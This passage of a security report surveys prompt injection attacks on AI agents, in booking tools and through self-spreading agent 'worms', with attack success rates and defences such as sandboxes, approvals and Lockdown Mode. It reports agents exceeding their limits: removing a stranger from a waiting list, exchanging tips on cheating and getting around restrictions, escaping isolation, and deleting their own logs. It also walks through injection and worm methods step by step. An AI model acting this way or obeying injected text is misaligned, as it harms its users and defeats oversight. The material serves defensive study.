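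Technical limits can fail too. Perplexity's block on local files missed other ways of writing the same address, but programmers know how to find and close gaps of that kind. They have no comparable method for prompt injection, and the weakness in the model will probably remain. A company can still decide whether an agent that has just read a stranger's invitation may open a password vault. The Decoder notes that such limits also make agents less useful, and that vendors often relax them under pressure from competitors.

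## Travel bookings: experiments with hijacked booking agents

There is less evidence about attacks on travel bookings than about the calendar attacks, which worked on widely used products. Most of the evidence on bookings comes from one experiment, in which the security company Tenable attacked an AI travel agent it had built, and from tests in a simulated travel agency. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have documented a case of criminals taking over a booking agent. Such cases may have gone unnoticed, though, because a traveller who finds a wrong booking may well assume the agent made a mistake and never suspect an attacker.

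Criminals have also exploited AI to mislead travellers without taking control of an agent. Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, reports that scammers have tricked Google into displaying fake call centre numbers, costing travellers thousands of dollars. ABC7 Chicago's *Scammers pretending to be travel agents to access customer booking information* (2026) describes a scam that needs no AI, in which people pose as travel websites and persuade hotels to hand over guests' details. While such simple methods work, criminals may have little reason to hijack a booking agent.

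### Tenable's travel agent in Copilot Studio

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes an agent that Tenable researchers built to take customer bookings. They used Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for creating agents without writing code. The agent kept its records in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing company data. The researchers filled these records with invented names and credit card details.

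The agent could create a booking, look one up to send the customer a summary, and update one if the customer wanted new dates or more guests. Written instructions restricted what it should do. When the researchers asked which actions it could perform, it refused to answer. They then presented the same request as part of the agent's own instructions, and it listed all its actions.

Next, Tenable made a plain request for bookings 23 to 25. It had given the agent an action that fetches a single record, so that a customer could see only one booking at a time. The agent ran the action once for each number and returned all three customers' card details in one message.

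An agent that fetches records one at a time can still show a customer someone else's record. According to Tenable, nothing checked that the person in the chat had made the booking, so a single record could have exposed a stranger's card. The booking numbers were also easy to guess because they ran in sequence.

The researchers used a prompt injection to get the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. The agent could do this because its permission to update bookings, which it needed for changing dates, covered every field in the record, including the price.

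Here a customer hijacked the agent, whereas in the calendar attacks a stranger's text took over someone else's assistant. The agent acted with the travel company's permissions, so the attack put other customers at risk, who had never joined the conversation and would have seen nothing. The company might have noticed one customer looking up several bookings if it recorded the agent's actions, as Tenable recommends.

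The experiment shows that this mistake is easy to make, but not how many travel companies have made it. Tenable, which sells a product for securing AI systems, chose the agent's permissions itself. It does not describe a hotel or payment system connected to the records. A real hotel might have questioned a free booking before the guest arrived, but nobody could have undone the leak of card numbers.

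### AgentDojo's simulated travel agency

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested many more attacks with *AgentDojo*, a benchmark, or standard set of tests for comparing models. It has separate simulated environments for office work, Slack, travel and banking. The travel environment gives an agent 28 tools for tasks such as finding and reserving flights, restaurants and rental cars. It pairs each of 20 user tasks with each of seven attacker tasks, making 140 combinations.

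In one travel task, the user asks for the cheapest top-rated hotel in London on 3 June 2024. In one attack, the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for the same night. A test that combines them would run as follows:

1. The agent searches for hotels in London.
2. One of the results, such as a hotel review, contains the attacker's text. It claims to be an important message from the user and tells the agent to book the Paris hotel first.
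3. The agent either ignores the text or calls its reservation tool for Paris.
4. A program inspects the simulated bookings to see whether the attacker succeeded.

Across all four environments, this kind of message succeeded in 47.7% of tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 33.9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11.3% on Claude 3 Opus. The rate was below 1% for Command R+, but that model completed only a quarter of its ordinary tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they attempted it.

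One travel attack never fully succeeded against GPT-4o. It required the agent to book the expensive Paris hotel and also email the user's personal information to the attacker. The model often did only one of these, which the benchmark counted as a failed attack, but a real traveller would still have had an unwanted hotel bill or a privacy breach.

The most effective defence in the original tests was a tool filter, which cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. The agent had to choose its tools before it read any outside text and could not use others later, so an agent that was only summarising reviews would have no reservation tool to misuse. But in 17% of the tests, the user's task needed the same tools as the attack. The case with the two hotels is probably an example, since an agent that can reserve a room in London can use the same tool to reserve one in Paris.

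Even stricter separation would not prevent a subtler attack that Debenedetti and colleagues describe, in which a hotel's listing contains an instruction for the model to always choose that hotel. The user asked for a recommendation and receives one, so the agent takes no unexpected action. A dishonest hotel would have an obvious reason to try this.

### Scores for newer models

The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*). Newer models resist its standard attacks much better. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested seven models, most of them in versions available in September 2026. They compared AgentDojo's standard attacks, which ask for something unrelated to the user's request, with attacks that ask for a slightly wrong version of that request.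 The table gives the success rates for four of the models.

| Model | Unrelated request, one try | Unrelated request, three tries | Slightly wrong version, one try | Slightly wrong version, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 1.5% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 32.2% |

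In an example from the banking environment, the user wants to schedule a payment for 1 April and the attacker's text changes the date to 2 April. For a traveller, the equivalent would be a hotel booked for the wrong night. This could be expensive, and it could be hard to spot because most of the booking would be correct.

The table is not a forecast for travel, because Gong and colleagues combined the results from all four environments and did not show that these attacks help someone with a fixed goal, such as stealing money. They also judged the two kinds of attack differently. For an unrelated request, they generally checked the state of the simulated accounts, but a wrong version could count as a success if the agent called the right tool with the attacker's details.

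The scores also can't be compared directly with those from 2024. Gong and colleagues inserted a bare instruction without the false "important message" around it, so their standard attacks were probably weaker. But other results suggest that the improvement is real. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used the original message on Claude Haiku 4.5 and succeeded in only 0.3% of tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that in a public competition where people wrote their own attacks, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action only 1% to 3% of the time, compared with about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

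### Attackers who adapt to the defences

Ma and colleagues imitated an attacker who keeps rewording a message by having a second AI model rewrite each attack over six rounds. The model received the success rate of each version, but no information about which defence was in use. They tested ten defences this way in AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments.

One defence, PIGuard, removes sentences that look like instructions before the agent reads them. On GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, it blocked every fixed attack, but 28% of the rewritten ones succeeded. In a banking example, the rewritten attack looked like an ordinary notice that the payee's account had changed, with no obvious command for the filter to remove.

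Travel was the hardest environment to attack. With the same model and filter, the rewritten attacks succeeded in 8.6% of travel tests. The rate rose to 15.7% when the attacking model was given the user requests that each version of an attack had worked on. A real attacker would seldom know that much about a traveller's request.

The benchmark's travel requests may partly explain the lower rate. Ma and colleagues found that attacks generally work better when the user leaves more of the decision to outside text. Of the 20 travel requests, 13 specify everything the agent needs, and the other seven leave only details open. None tells the agent to do whatever a message or web page requires. A person who forwards a conference email and writes "sort out what I need" gives an attacker more opportunity than any of these requests.

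Stronger defences can make an agent less useful. CaMeL plans the agent's actions from the user's request alone and checks where the details of each action came from. It was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed.

### What a hijacked booking could cost

A travel account often holds a saved card, a passport number and loyalty points. The security company DataDome warns, according to TravelMole, that criminals who take over an agent could make bookings, steal points and access passport and payment details. The warning describes possible attacks rather than reported cases.

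An airline's website can charge a saved card when someone confirms a purchase, so a hijacked agent could spend money without seeing the card number. Stolen points might go unnoticed for longer because they don't appear on a bank statement.

A cancelled booking can also be harder to restore than a deleted meeting. If a hijacked agent cancels a traveller's non-refundable ticket, she may have to buy another at a last-minute price. A cancellation email would normally warn her, but the hijacked agent could archive the message if it also manages her inbox.

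She might then struggle to get her money back, because an agent she had authorised placed the order from her own account. Ordinary fraud victims already find this difficult. Baker, in *Booking.com replaces customer service staff with AI*, describes a woman who lost €2,025 in a scam on the site. When she phoned the helpline, an AI agent answered, and she "went round and round in circles" trying to explain the fraud.

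Criminals can also exploit an itinerary without altering the booking. On 13 April 2026, hackers accessed Booking.com customers' information, according to TravelAwaits. They obtained names, contact details and booking information but not payment data, Hospitality Today's *Booking.com hack highlights rising sophistication of cybercrime* reports. Such data includes the guest's destination, dates, hotel and messages to the hotel. The newsletter Spies, Lies & Cybercrime calls it "targeting intelligence" because it lets a criminal impersonate the hotel convincingly.

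Criminals can use these details quickly. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) describes a traveller who received a phishing message in Booking.com's app minutes after reserving a room in California. The message carried the hotel's name, and criminals had stolen the hotel's login. Security companies call such scams "reservation hijacking", although the scammer may leave the reservation unchanged and ask the guest for more money.

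A hijacked agent could leak the same information about every trip its owner has planned. The harm could be physical as well as financial, because an itinerary shows where the owner will sleep and when their home may be empty. They might have to change hotels even after revoking the agent's access.

### What live airline and hotel sites would stop

AgentDojo's travel agency contains only made-up data, with no bank to check the card and no airline to ask for a second proof of identity. The tests can therefore show whether a model tries to make the attacker's booking, but not whether a real company would accept it.

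When the consultancy Bain tested agents that had not been hijacked on live travel sites, anti-bot puzzles, two-factor logins, identity checks and time-outs frequently interrupted the booking (*Is the airline industry ready for agent-led bookings?*). The same obstacles would presumably stop some hijacked agents.

However, these checks are meant to establish who is using the site, not whether the traveller wanted a hotel in Paris. A hijacked agent may face few of them if its owner has already logged in and saved a card. Bain also urges airlines to adapt their systems to agents, which could remove obstacles for hijacked agents as well as legitimate ones.

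Some live booking systems have weak checks. In August 2026, TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* relayed an Australian report about a man named Andrew, whose AI agent hacked a class waiting list when he asked it to book him a place. The agent moved him up the list and removed someone ahead of him. No outside attacker was involved, but someone who hijacked such an agent might have been able to do the same.

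On 11 November 2026, United Airlines announced that it would block customers' AI agents from managing reservations and buying flights, warning of exposed passwords and "unintended purchases, account changes, or use of MileagePlus miles", according to *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* (Smalley, 2026). The airline also pointed out that a human must confirm at check-in that the bags contain no banned items such as explosives. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, also wants to avoid a new intermediary between the airline and its customers.

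The ban can stop a hijacked agent only if United can tell the agent from a person, which Smalley reports is increasingly difficult for airlines and banks. According to Cross, United reserves the right to cancel any reservation that breaks the rule, so the ban could also make a traveller lose a flight that her agent booked exactly as she asked.

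## Messages that pass an attack from one agent to another

In the calendar attacks, an outsider had to reach each victim separately. An agent that can send messages may reach some victims for the attacker, because it can forward, under its owner's name, the text that misled it.

Suppose a stranger's email contains instructions that mislead the traveller's agent. If the agent copies them into its next Slack update, her colleagues' agents will read them in a message from her account. A filter for unknown senders won't stop that message, and a model that resists instructions from strangers may follow them when they come from a colleague. If one of those agents also copies the instructions, they can reach people the stranger has never heard of.

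A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The attacks in this section copy only text, and they work only if agents follow the instructions in it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) instead describes a program that uses an AI model to work out how to break into each new machine.

### Morris II

In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated the first worm of this kind, using AI email assistants. They named it Morris II after the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in 1988. Cohen and Nassi later worked on the calendar attacks on Gemini.

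The assistants answered email automatically. To write a reply, an assistant searched its owner's stored mail for the messages most relevant to the new one and gave them to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The attack used this store of old mail to spread:

1. The attacker sent a message that asked for a meeting and also contained instructions for the model.
2. The assistant stored the message with the rest of its owner's mail.
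3. Someone else wrote to the owner, and the assistant retrieved the attacker's message as relevant background.
4. The model followed the instructions. It copied them into its reply and added email addresses and phone numbers from the owner's other mail.
5. The recipient's assistant stored the reply and could then pass on the instructions in the same way.

The attack did not require anyone to click on anything. The researchers tested it on their own laptops, using GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, an email program they had written, and 50 real emails from one researcher's account.

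How well the attack spread depended on how many old emails the assistant retrieved. With five or ten, both models always followed the attacker's instructions when his message was included, but it was included only 5% to 10% of the time. With 35 or more, it was usually included, but Gemini followed the instructions at most 30% of the time. The attack spread best with 20 to 30 emails, where Cohen and colleagues estimated that Gemini would pass it on once in every two to five emails received.

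Cohen and colleagues later repeated the work with 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five replies compromised a new assistant, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The team also built a filter that caught every copy of the worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages.

In the published examples of the Morris II worm, the assistant's reply began with the attacker's instructions, written out twice, and ended with a list of its owner's contacts. Anyone who read the reply would have noticed the attack, but an automatic assistant sends it before anyone reads it.

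### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* reports on six OpenClaw agents that twenty researchers attacked for two weeks. In February 2026 the agents ran around the clock on separate virtual machines. They had many more tools than an email assistant, with email accounts, Discord, file storage and unrestricted permission to run commands. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong.

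Agents often obeyed people who were not their owners. One researcher complained to an agent called Ash about a lost email, said time was running out, and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, followed by the full text of nine emails unrelated to the researcher. An attacker could use such a list to choose the next targets.

Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number from its owner's mail. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it without redacting the Social Security number, bank account or medical details.

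In a third case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. Ash refused about half the time, and the researcher then reworded the instructions until it complied. Ash removed people from the server and emailed another agent, Flux, to try to make it shut down.

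Ash also shared the link with other agents without being told to. As with Moltbook's heartbeat file, one edit to the document could then have changed the instructions for all of them. The paper does not describe any of the other agents acting on the document.

After the two weeks, a researcher posed as Ash's owner using the display-name trick that had already fooled Ash. She reported an invented emergency, accused a named person of planning violence, and told Ash to warn everyone. Ash emailed its entire contact list and tried to post the claim on Moltbook, but the site had suspended Ash's account. Within minutes, recipients of the email were asking about it.

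In an attempt that looked more like a worm, a researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system update containing encoded instructions telling other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false report of a data wipe. The agent decoded the text, recognised an attempt to steal data and refused. A false warning from an apparent owner had spread more easily than this obvious attack code. These are single cases, so they show what can happen but not how often.

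### Infection rates among OpenClaw agents

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, measured how often one OpenClaw agent could infect another. The infected agent tried to persuade its target to add instructions to AGENTS.md, its file of rules. These instructions made the target carry out the attacker's task at the start of each session and send the same instructions to others when it replied in a shared channel. The researchers counted a success only if the target saved the instructions, carried out the task and passed the instructions on.

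The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. It worked best when the infected agent recommended a malicious skill (82%), and less often through a direct message (55%) or a linked web page (51%). The model also made a large difference:

| Model | Success on the first try | Success within three tries | New infections per round with five contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 4.2 |
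| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 3.9 |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 2.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 2.0 |

The last column multiplies the three-try rate by five, the number of contacts that the researchers assumed an agent would have in each round.

Another test measured how far a chain of infections could run, up to a limit of five steps. Chains that used a skill averaged 4.8 steps and those that used a web page averaged 4.1, because every agent received an identical copy of the instructions. Chains that used direct messages averaged 3.0 steps. In these, each model reworded the instructions slightly, and they became vaguer from one agent to the next.

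The test conditions favoured the attacker. All the agents ran on one computer and talked through a simulated channel, with no people to object and no other conversation to distract the agents. Each attempt could last up to eight turns. None of the five models came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Zhang, Wei and colleagues expect the attack to spread more slowly and succeed less often in real use. But an adapted version succeeded in 57% of trials on a separate program called Hermes Agent, so the problem is not confined to OpenClaw.

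Blocking dangerous commands stopped the agents from carrying out the attacker's task, but they still sent the instructions to other agents. They became "asymptomatic carriers" that did no visible harm to their owners. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the spread by preventing the agent from changing the real AGENTS.md, but none of the 82 public configuration files that the researchers could read had the sandbox switched on.

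Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, got an attack to travel three steps between agents built on different programs. They worded the attack so that it would keep its meaning when an agent summarised it. They withheld the names of the three programs while the developers worked on fixes. They described the agents' compliance only as "high" or "lower", so their results can't be compared with AgentWorm's rates.

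### Spread by persuasion

An idea can also spread between agents without disguised set-up instructions. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) placed six agents on a shared programming project and gave one a belief to promote using only messages. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely. When the first agent could message only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest, the belief usually spread no further.

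A short warning about such ideas made agents almost immune to them. Written rules worked less well against AgentWorm. The most specific rules, which told agents never to change their own files at an outsider's request, cut its success rate from 65% to 37% on the four models tested. One possible reason is that AgentWorm's instructions end up in AGENTS.md, where the model reads them beside the owner's rules and may give both equal weight.

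In simulations, OpenAI's automated attack system, GPT-Red, found self-copying prompts that work on some of the company's own models (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In one simulation, an agent that was supposed to answer an email also copied the original message, including the attacker's instructions, into its reply. In a simulated Slack workspace, an agent using GPT-5.5 sent messages for the attacker and reposted the attack. OpenAI's examples each show one agent copying the attack, but not a second agent reading that copy and making another.

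### When an attack dies out and when it grows

Whether an attack keeps spreading depends on how many new agents each compromised agent infects, on average. Suppose each one messages ten others, 30% of those read and process the message, and the text misleads 20% of those that do:

10 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.6

A hundred compromised agents would infect 60 more, which would infect 36, and then about 22. The attack would die out after about 150 new infections. Above 1, each group of infections is larger than the last. Any one of the changes below is enough to get there:

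| What changes | Calculation | New infections per compromised agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent posts in a larger channel and reaches 20 others | 20 × 0.30 × 0.20 | 1.2 |
| More agents check new messages automatically, so 60% process it | 10 × 0.60 × 0.20 | 1.2 |
| The text misleads 40%, as it did with Kimi-K2.5 in AgentWorm | 10 × 0.30 × 0.40 | 1.2 |
| The agent stays compromised and later messages ten more | 20 × 0.30 × 0.20 | 1.2 |
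| All three original figures rise by a fifth | 12 × 0.36 × 0.24 | 1.04 |

The last row may be the most realistic, because an attacker needs no breakthrough if people connect a few more agents and let them read a little more data.

AgentWorm's estimates assume that all five contacts process the message. If only 30% did, the estimate for Kimi-K2.5 would fall from 2.0 to 0.6 new infections per round. But an infected agent can try again in the next round. The paper's main forecast assumes that owners clean up 5% of infected agents per round, so an agent would stay infected for about 20 rounds on average. Even 0.6 new infections per round would then cause an outbreak.

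The calculation assumes that all agents are equally easy to mislead, every message reaches someone new, the text stays equally effective, and nobody raises the alarm. These simplifications mostly make the spread look faster than it would be. For example, colleagues mostly write to each other, so many copies would go to agents that are already compromised. However, an average can also hide one agent that posts to a channel with thousands of members.

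Even if each compromised agent infects 1.2 others on average, an attack that starts with one agent would still die out by chance about two times in three, assuming each recipient responds independently. An attacker can make this less likely by starting in many places at once, for example with an altered Moltbook post or a malicious skill. That would also make an attack with an average of 0.6 worthwhile, because a thousand initial victims would lead to about 1,500 more.

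### Whether it has happened outside experiments

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have documented a self-copying prompt spreading among real people's agents. OpenAI saw no effect outside its simulations, according to Cross. *The Promptware Kill Chain* counts three AI worms among the 36 attacks it surveyed up to January, including AgentHopper, a demonstration in which AI coding assistants spread an attack through code repositories. The security writer Miessler still wrote of such an outbreak as a future event in August, in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*. He expects attackers to wait until more people have agents reading their email and texts.

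The "wake-up" skill on ClawHub contained instructions for agents to recruit others, but there seems to be no public evidence that it spread between agents. Spread on a small scale could go unnoticed, however, because each copy would come from a real account and might look like an ordinary update.

The nearest known case involved OpenAI's own agents, with no outside attacker. In 2026, they used a German programmers' wiki as a message board, according to 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters report. Two researchers found more than 15,000 edits in which the agents exchanged tips on cheating at their tasks and getting around OpenAI's restrictions. When the site's administrators began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, an agent pointed others to a backup whose name began with "ZZZ". The article does not describe a text that made each agent reading it copy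 it, only agents passing on advice. But anyone could edit the wiki, so an attacker could have left instructions there too.

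## Measures that limit how far a compromise spreads

An attack that spreads through messages stops at any agent that needs its owner's approval to send them, if the owner refuses. Approval is one of several measures that can keep a compromise from spreading to other agents. None of them deals with all three kinds of control, and each makes an agent less convenient or more expensive to run.

| Measure | Account impersonation | Agent hijacking | Token theft | Cost |
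|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate environment for each agent | Little effect | Can keep a hijacked agent away from other owners' data | Can keep it away from other owners' tokens | More machines to run, and agents cannot easily share work |
| Narrow, short-lived tokens that the model cannot read | Limits how long a stolen platform key works | Limits what the agent can do | Makes tokens harder to copy and less useful to a thief | Some tasks fail, and owners have to reconnect accounts |
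| Human approval | Helps only if the question reaches the real owner | Can stop individual actions | No effect | Interruptions |
| Records the customer can inspect | Can reveal false posts | Can reveal unwanted actions | Help only if they come from the linked service | The records themselves contain private data |
| Fast revocation | Ends it once the platform replaces the key | Cuts off the agent's access but leaves the hostile text in place | Ends it | The agent stops working |

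### Separate environments

A platform can give each agent its own container or virtual machine, with its own files and network connections. If a stranger's email hijacks the traveller's agent, the agent should be unable to reach other customers' data. It can still misuse her calendar, because she gave it access to it.

Agents on separate machines usually still share something. ChatGPT's containers shared a package store, which Check Point turned into a channel between accounts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, mentions a more serious failure in OpenAI's internal tests of agents whose model had some safeguards reduced. The agents got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

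### Four agents tested like operating systems

Operating systems have long had to run programs that nobody fully trusts. The kernel, the central part of the system, controls which files a program may open and stops it from reading another program's memory. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's software should treat the model the same way and enforce limits on it whatever it decides.

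One study tested 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three similar agents. The attacker either sent the agent messages through a permitted account or got it to install a malicious skill. All four agents ran on Qwen3.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and an attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

| Agent | Design | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
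|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features and no sandbox by default | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted container | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | A new version of the idea, built for security | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | A small program that is easy to review | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a person told the agent a secret and a different person obtained it by asking. The agents checked who was allowed to contact them but did not keep each person's conversations and files separate, so the model could read everyone's. Pirch and colleagues recommend a separate store and workspace for each person. Steinberger says OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person, which makes its result less surprising, but families and teams do share agents.

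In one test, the researchers told the agent to message an account that had never contacted it. The four programs are designed around replying to people who write to them, but none enforced this. They filtered incoming messages by sender but did not filter outgoing messages by recipient. A list of permitted recipients would have stopped the message and would also slow a self-copying attack, but the agent could not write to a new hotel until its owner had added the address.

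Sandboxes did better. Nanobot's sandbox blocked all five attacks on the computer and the agent's own settings, but owners have to switch it on. IronClaw and NemoClaw each blocked four of the five and let the other through because of small mistakes. The tests used an April version of OpenClaw, so the results do not reflect the repairs made after its outside audit.

### Tokens kept away from the model

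If a connector attaches the token after the model has written its request, a hijacked model cannot reveal the token because it does not have it. Pirch and colleagues tested a related weakness by putting a secret in a file in the user's home folder and asking each agent to send it. OpenClaw sent the secret, but the other three agents could not.

Keeping tokens where the agent cannot read them protects them from the agent, but not from someone who breaks into the platform that stores them, as the thieves did at Drift. Short token lifetimes and narrow scopes matter more against that kind of theft. Both are hard to maintain, because an agent that works overnight needs a refresh token and one that moves meetings needs permission to edit them.

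OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* recommends using a connected app instead of the browser when the app can do the job. Unlike most website logins, the app's token at least has a scope that limits what an agent can do with it.

### What a Dot's login approval protects

Dots gained the ability to log in with saved passwords on 2 December, as Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) describes the process from OpenAI's help pages. If the traveller's Dot needs her airline account, it works roughly like this:

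1. The Dot asks to open the airline's website, if she has kept the "Always ask" setting.
2. It asks to log in. She picks the saved login in 1Password, checks the website's address and approves.
3. The password reaches the Dot's browser without the model seeing it.
4. The Dot looks for another flight and asks her before it confirms the change.
5. It stays logged in until the session expires or she clears the browser's cookies.

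Withholding the password prevents a hijacked Dot from passing it to an attacker, who could try it on the user's other accounts. But the user approves the login once, not every visit. If a hostile email hijacks the Dot the next day, the airline account may still be logged in, so the Dot would not need to ask for the login or a two-factor check again. Notebookcheck made the same criticism of ChatGPT Work in August, arguing that the problem was the session left open, not the password.

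Other safeguards apply after the login. OpenAI designed the browser to ask for confirmation before a booking or payment, and Xcelcor reports that owners have to carry out the most sensitive actions themselves, such as changing a password. These rules cover actions that commit the owner to something, so they might not stop a hijacked Dot from reading the owner's passport number and upcoming trips.

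1Password describes a stricter arrangement for Anthropic's Claude, in which the owner has to approve every release of a password and each approval covers a single session. An agent working at night would have to wait until its owner woke up. The airline still decides how long a login lasts, so a hijacker might be able to use an open account until Claude's session ends.

### Approval before sending or buying

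Requiring approval can stop a hijacked agent before it does harm. American subscribers approve a Dot's purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet, according to Keverenge. OpenAI also lets owners write their own rules for a Dot and runs a separate check before the Dot acts.

Having owners approve messages could stop a self-copying attack from spreading. In the earlier calculation, an agent that reached 20 others infected 1.2 of them on average, so the attack grew. If owners refused half of the messages, that average would fall to 0.6 and the attack would die out. But owners would have to notice that something was wrong, and a few extra lines in a routine update are easy to miss.

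People also get used to approving requests. Pirch and colleagues warn that a malicious skill can exploit this "approval fatigue" by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones. A platform that asks less often has to decide which actions are safe, and it can misjudge them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had exempted a common network test. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how instructions hidden in a code file got the agent to leak secret keys through that test.

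The confirmation question also has to reach the right person in a form the attacker cannot answer, which did not happen at ServiceNow. It has to include the details that matter, because a prompt that only reads "Book hotel?" will not help the traveller notice that the date is off by one night.

OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses, Keverenge reported. Colleagues could then tell a Dot's messages from its owner's, which might make them more careful with odd requests. But the address might also give strangers another way to send the Dot instructions.

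### Lockdown Mode

Some ChatGPT users can turn on Lockdown Mode, which removes features to lower the risk of data theft. Mascellino (2026) reported in *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* that it reached company plans in February 2026 and personal accounts in June. Even if a prompt injection succeeds, the mode is meant to stop the hijacked model from sending anything out. The ability to send data out is the last part of Willison's lethal trifecta.

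According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, Lockdown Mode disables tools "deterministically", meaning by fixed rules that the model cannot override. ChatGPT can then read only saved copies of web pages, so it cannot hide stolen data in a request to an attacker's site. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* adds that deep research and agent mode stop working, ChatGPT cannot download files, and on personal accounts apps cannot make changes that would conflict with the mode's protections.

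An agent with these restrictions could not do much of what the traveller wants. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most people. Users can turn it off for a single chat, which is convenient, but they are most likely to do so when a task needs both the web and private data.

In Lockdown Mode, a hidden instruction can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer, and data can still leave through an app that remains connected. Administrators of company workspaces choose which apps stay on, and OpenAI warns them against letting an app write anything an attacker might be able to see. Calendar events can be visible to attackers, as Miggo showed when it got Gemini to copy private meetings into one.

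Check Point found that an HTML preview in a chat could open a pop-up window that escaped the mode's restrictions without using any of the tools the mode had turned off. The Hacker News reported in November that an attacker could have used the flaw to steal conversations, and that in the desktop app the victim would not have had to click anything. OpenAI had fixed the flaw on 18 September. Turning off the model's tools was still worthwhile, but it did not restrict every part of the app that could reach the internet.

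### Records the customer can inspect

In a Dot's Activity view, the owner can open a task and see each step the Dot took. Xcelcor recommends checking this view once a week. OpenAI offers administrators of eligible Enterprise and Edu accounts further records of how ChatGPT used connected apps.

A log is only useful if the attacker cannot change it. Pirch and colleagues asked four agents to delete the contents of their own logs, and all but Nanobot did. Most of these programs keep their logs in ordinary files that the agent can edit. The researchers recommend keeping logs outside the model's reach, in storage that lets the software add entries but not alter old ones. They also point out that logs contain private data, so a company that records everything an agent reads has another copy of its employees' email to protect.

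Even a complete list of an agent's actions can miss an instruction that has not yet taken effect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack called SpAIware, in which a hostile document planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. ChatGPT's Mac app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker. A user who could read the stored memories had some chance of finding the instructions. This is harder with Dots because, as Xcelcor reports, OpenAI says owners cannot currently view or delete a Dot's individual memories. Turning off memory in ChatGPT stops ChatGPT and the Dot from sharing memories but does not delete what the Dot has already saved.

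### Revoking access everywhere

A traveller who suspects that someone has taken over her Dot has to visit several places to cut off its access:

| Where | What she can do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The Dot's profile | Pause or delete the Dot | Tokens or cookies that a thief has already copied |
| ChatGPT's security settings | Log out of every session | The accounts she connected to ChatGPT |
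| The Dot's browser settings | Clear the cookies, which signs the Dot out of websites | Possibly the session itself, if the airline still accepts a copied cookie |
| ChatGPT's password settings | Disconnect 1Password | Websites where the Dot has already logged in |
| Google, Slack and the airline | Revoke ChatGPT's access and log out all devices | The email or event that hijacked the Dot |

OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* says the session list can show each device, its approximate location and when it signed in. This could help someone discover a stolen login, like the ones thieves took from Claude users. But people who log in through an employer's single sign-on can't use the feature, so they would have to ask an administrator.

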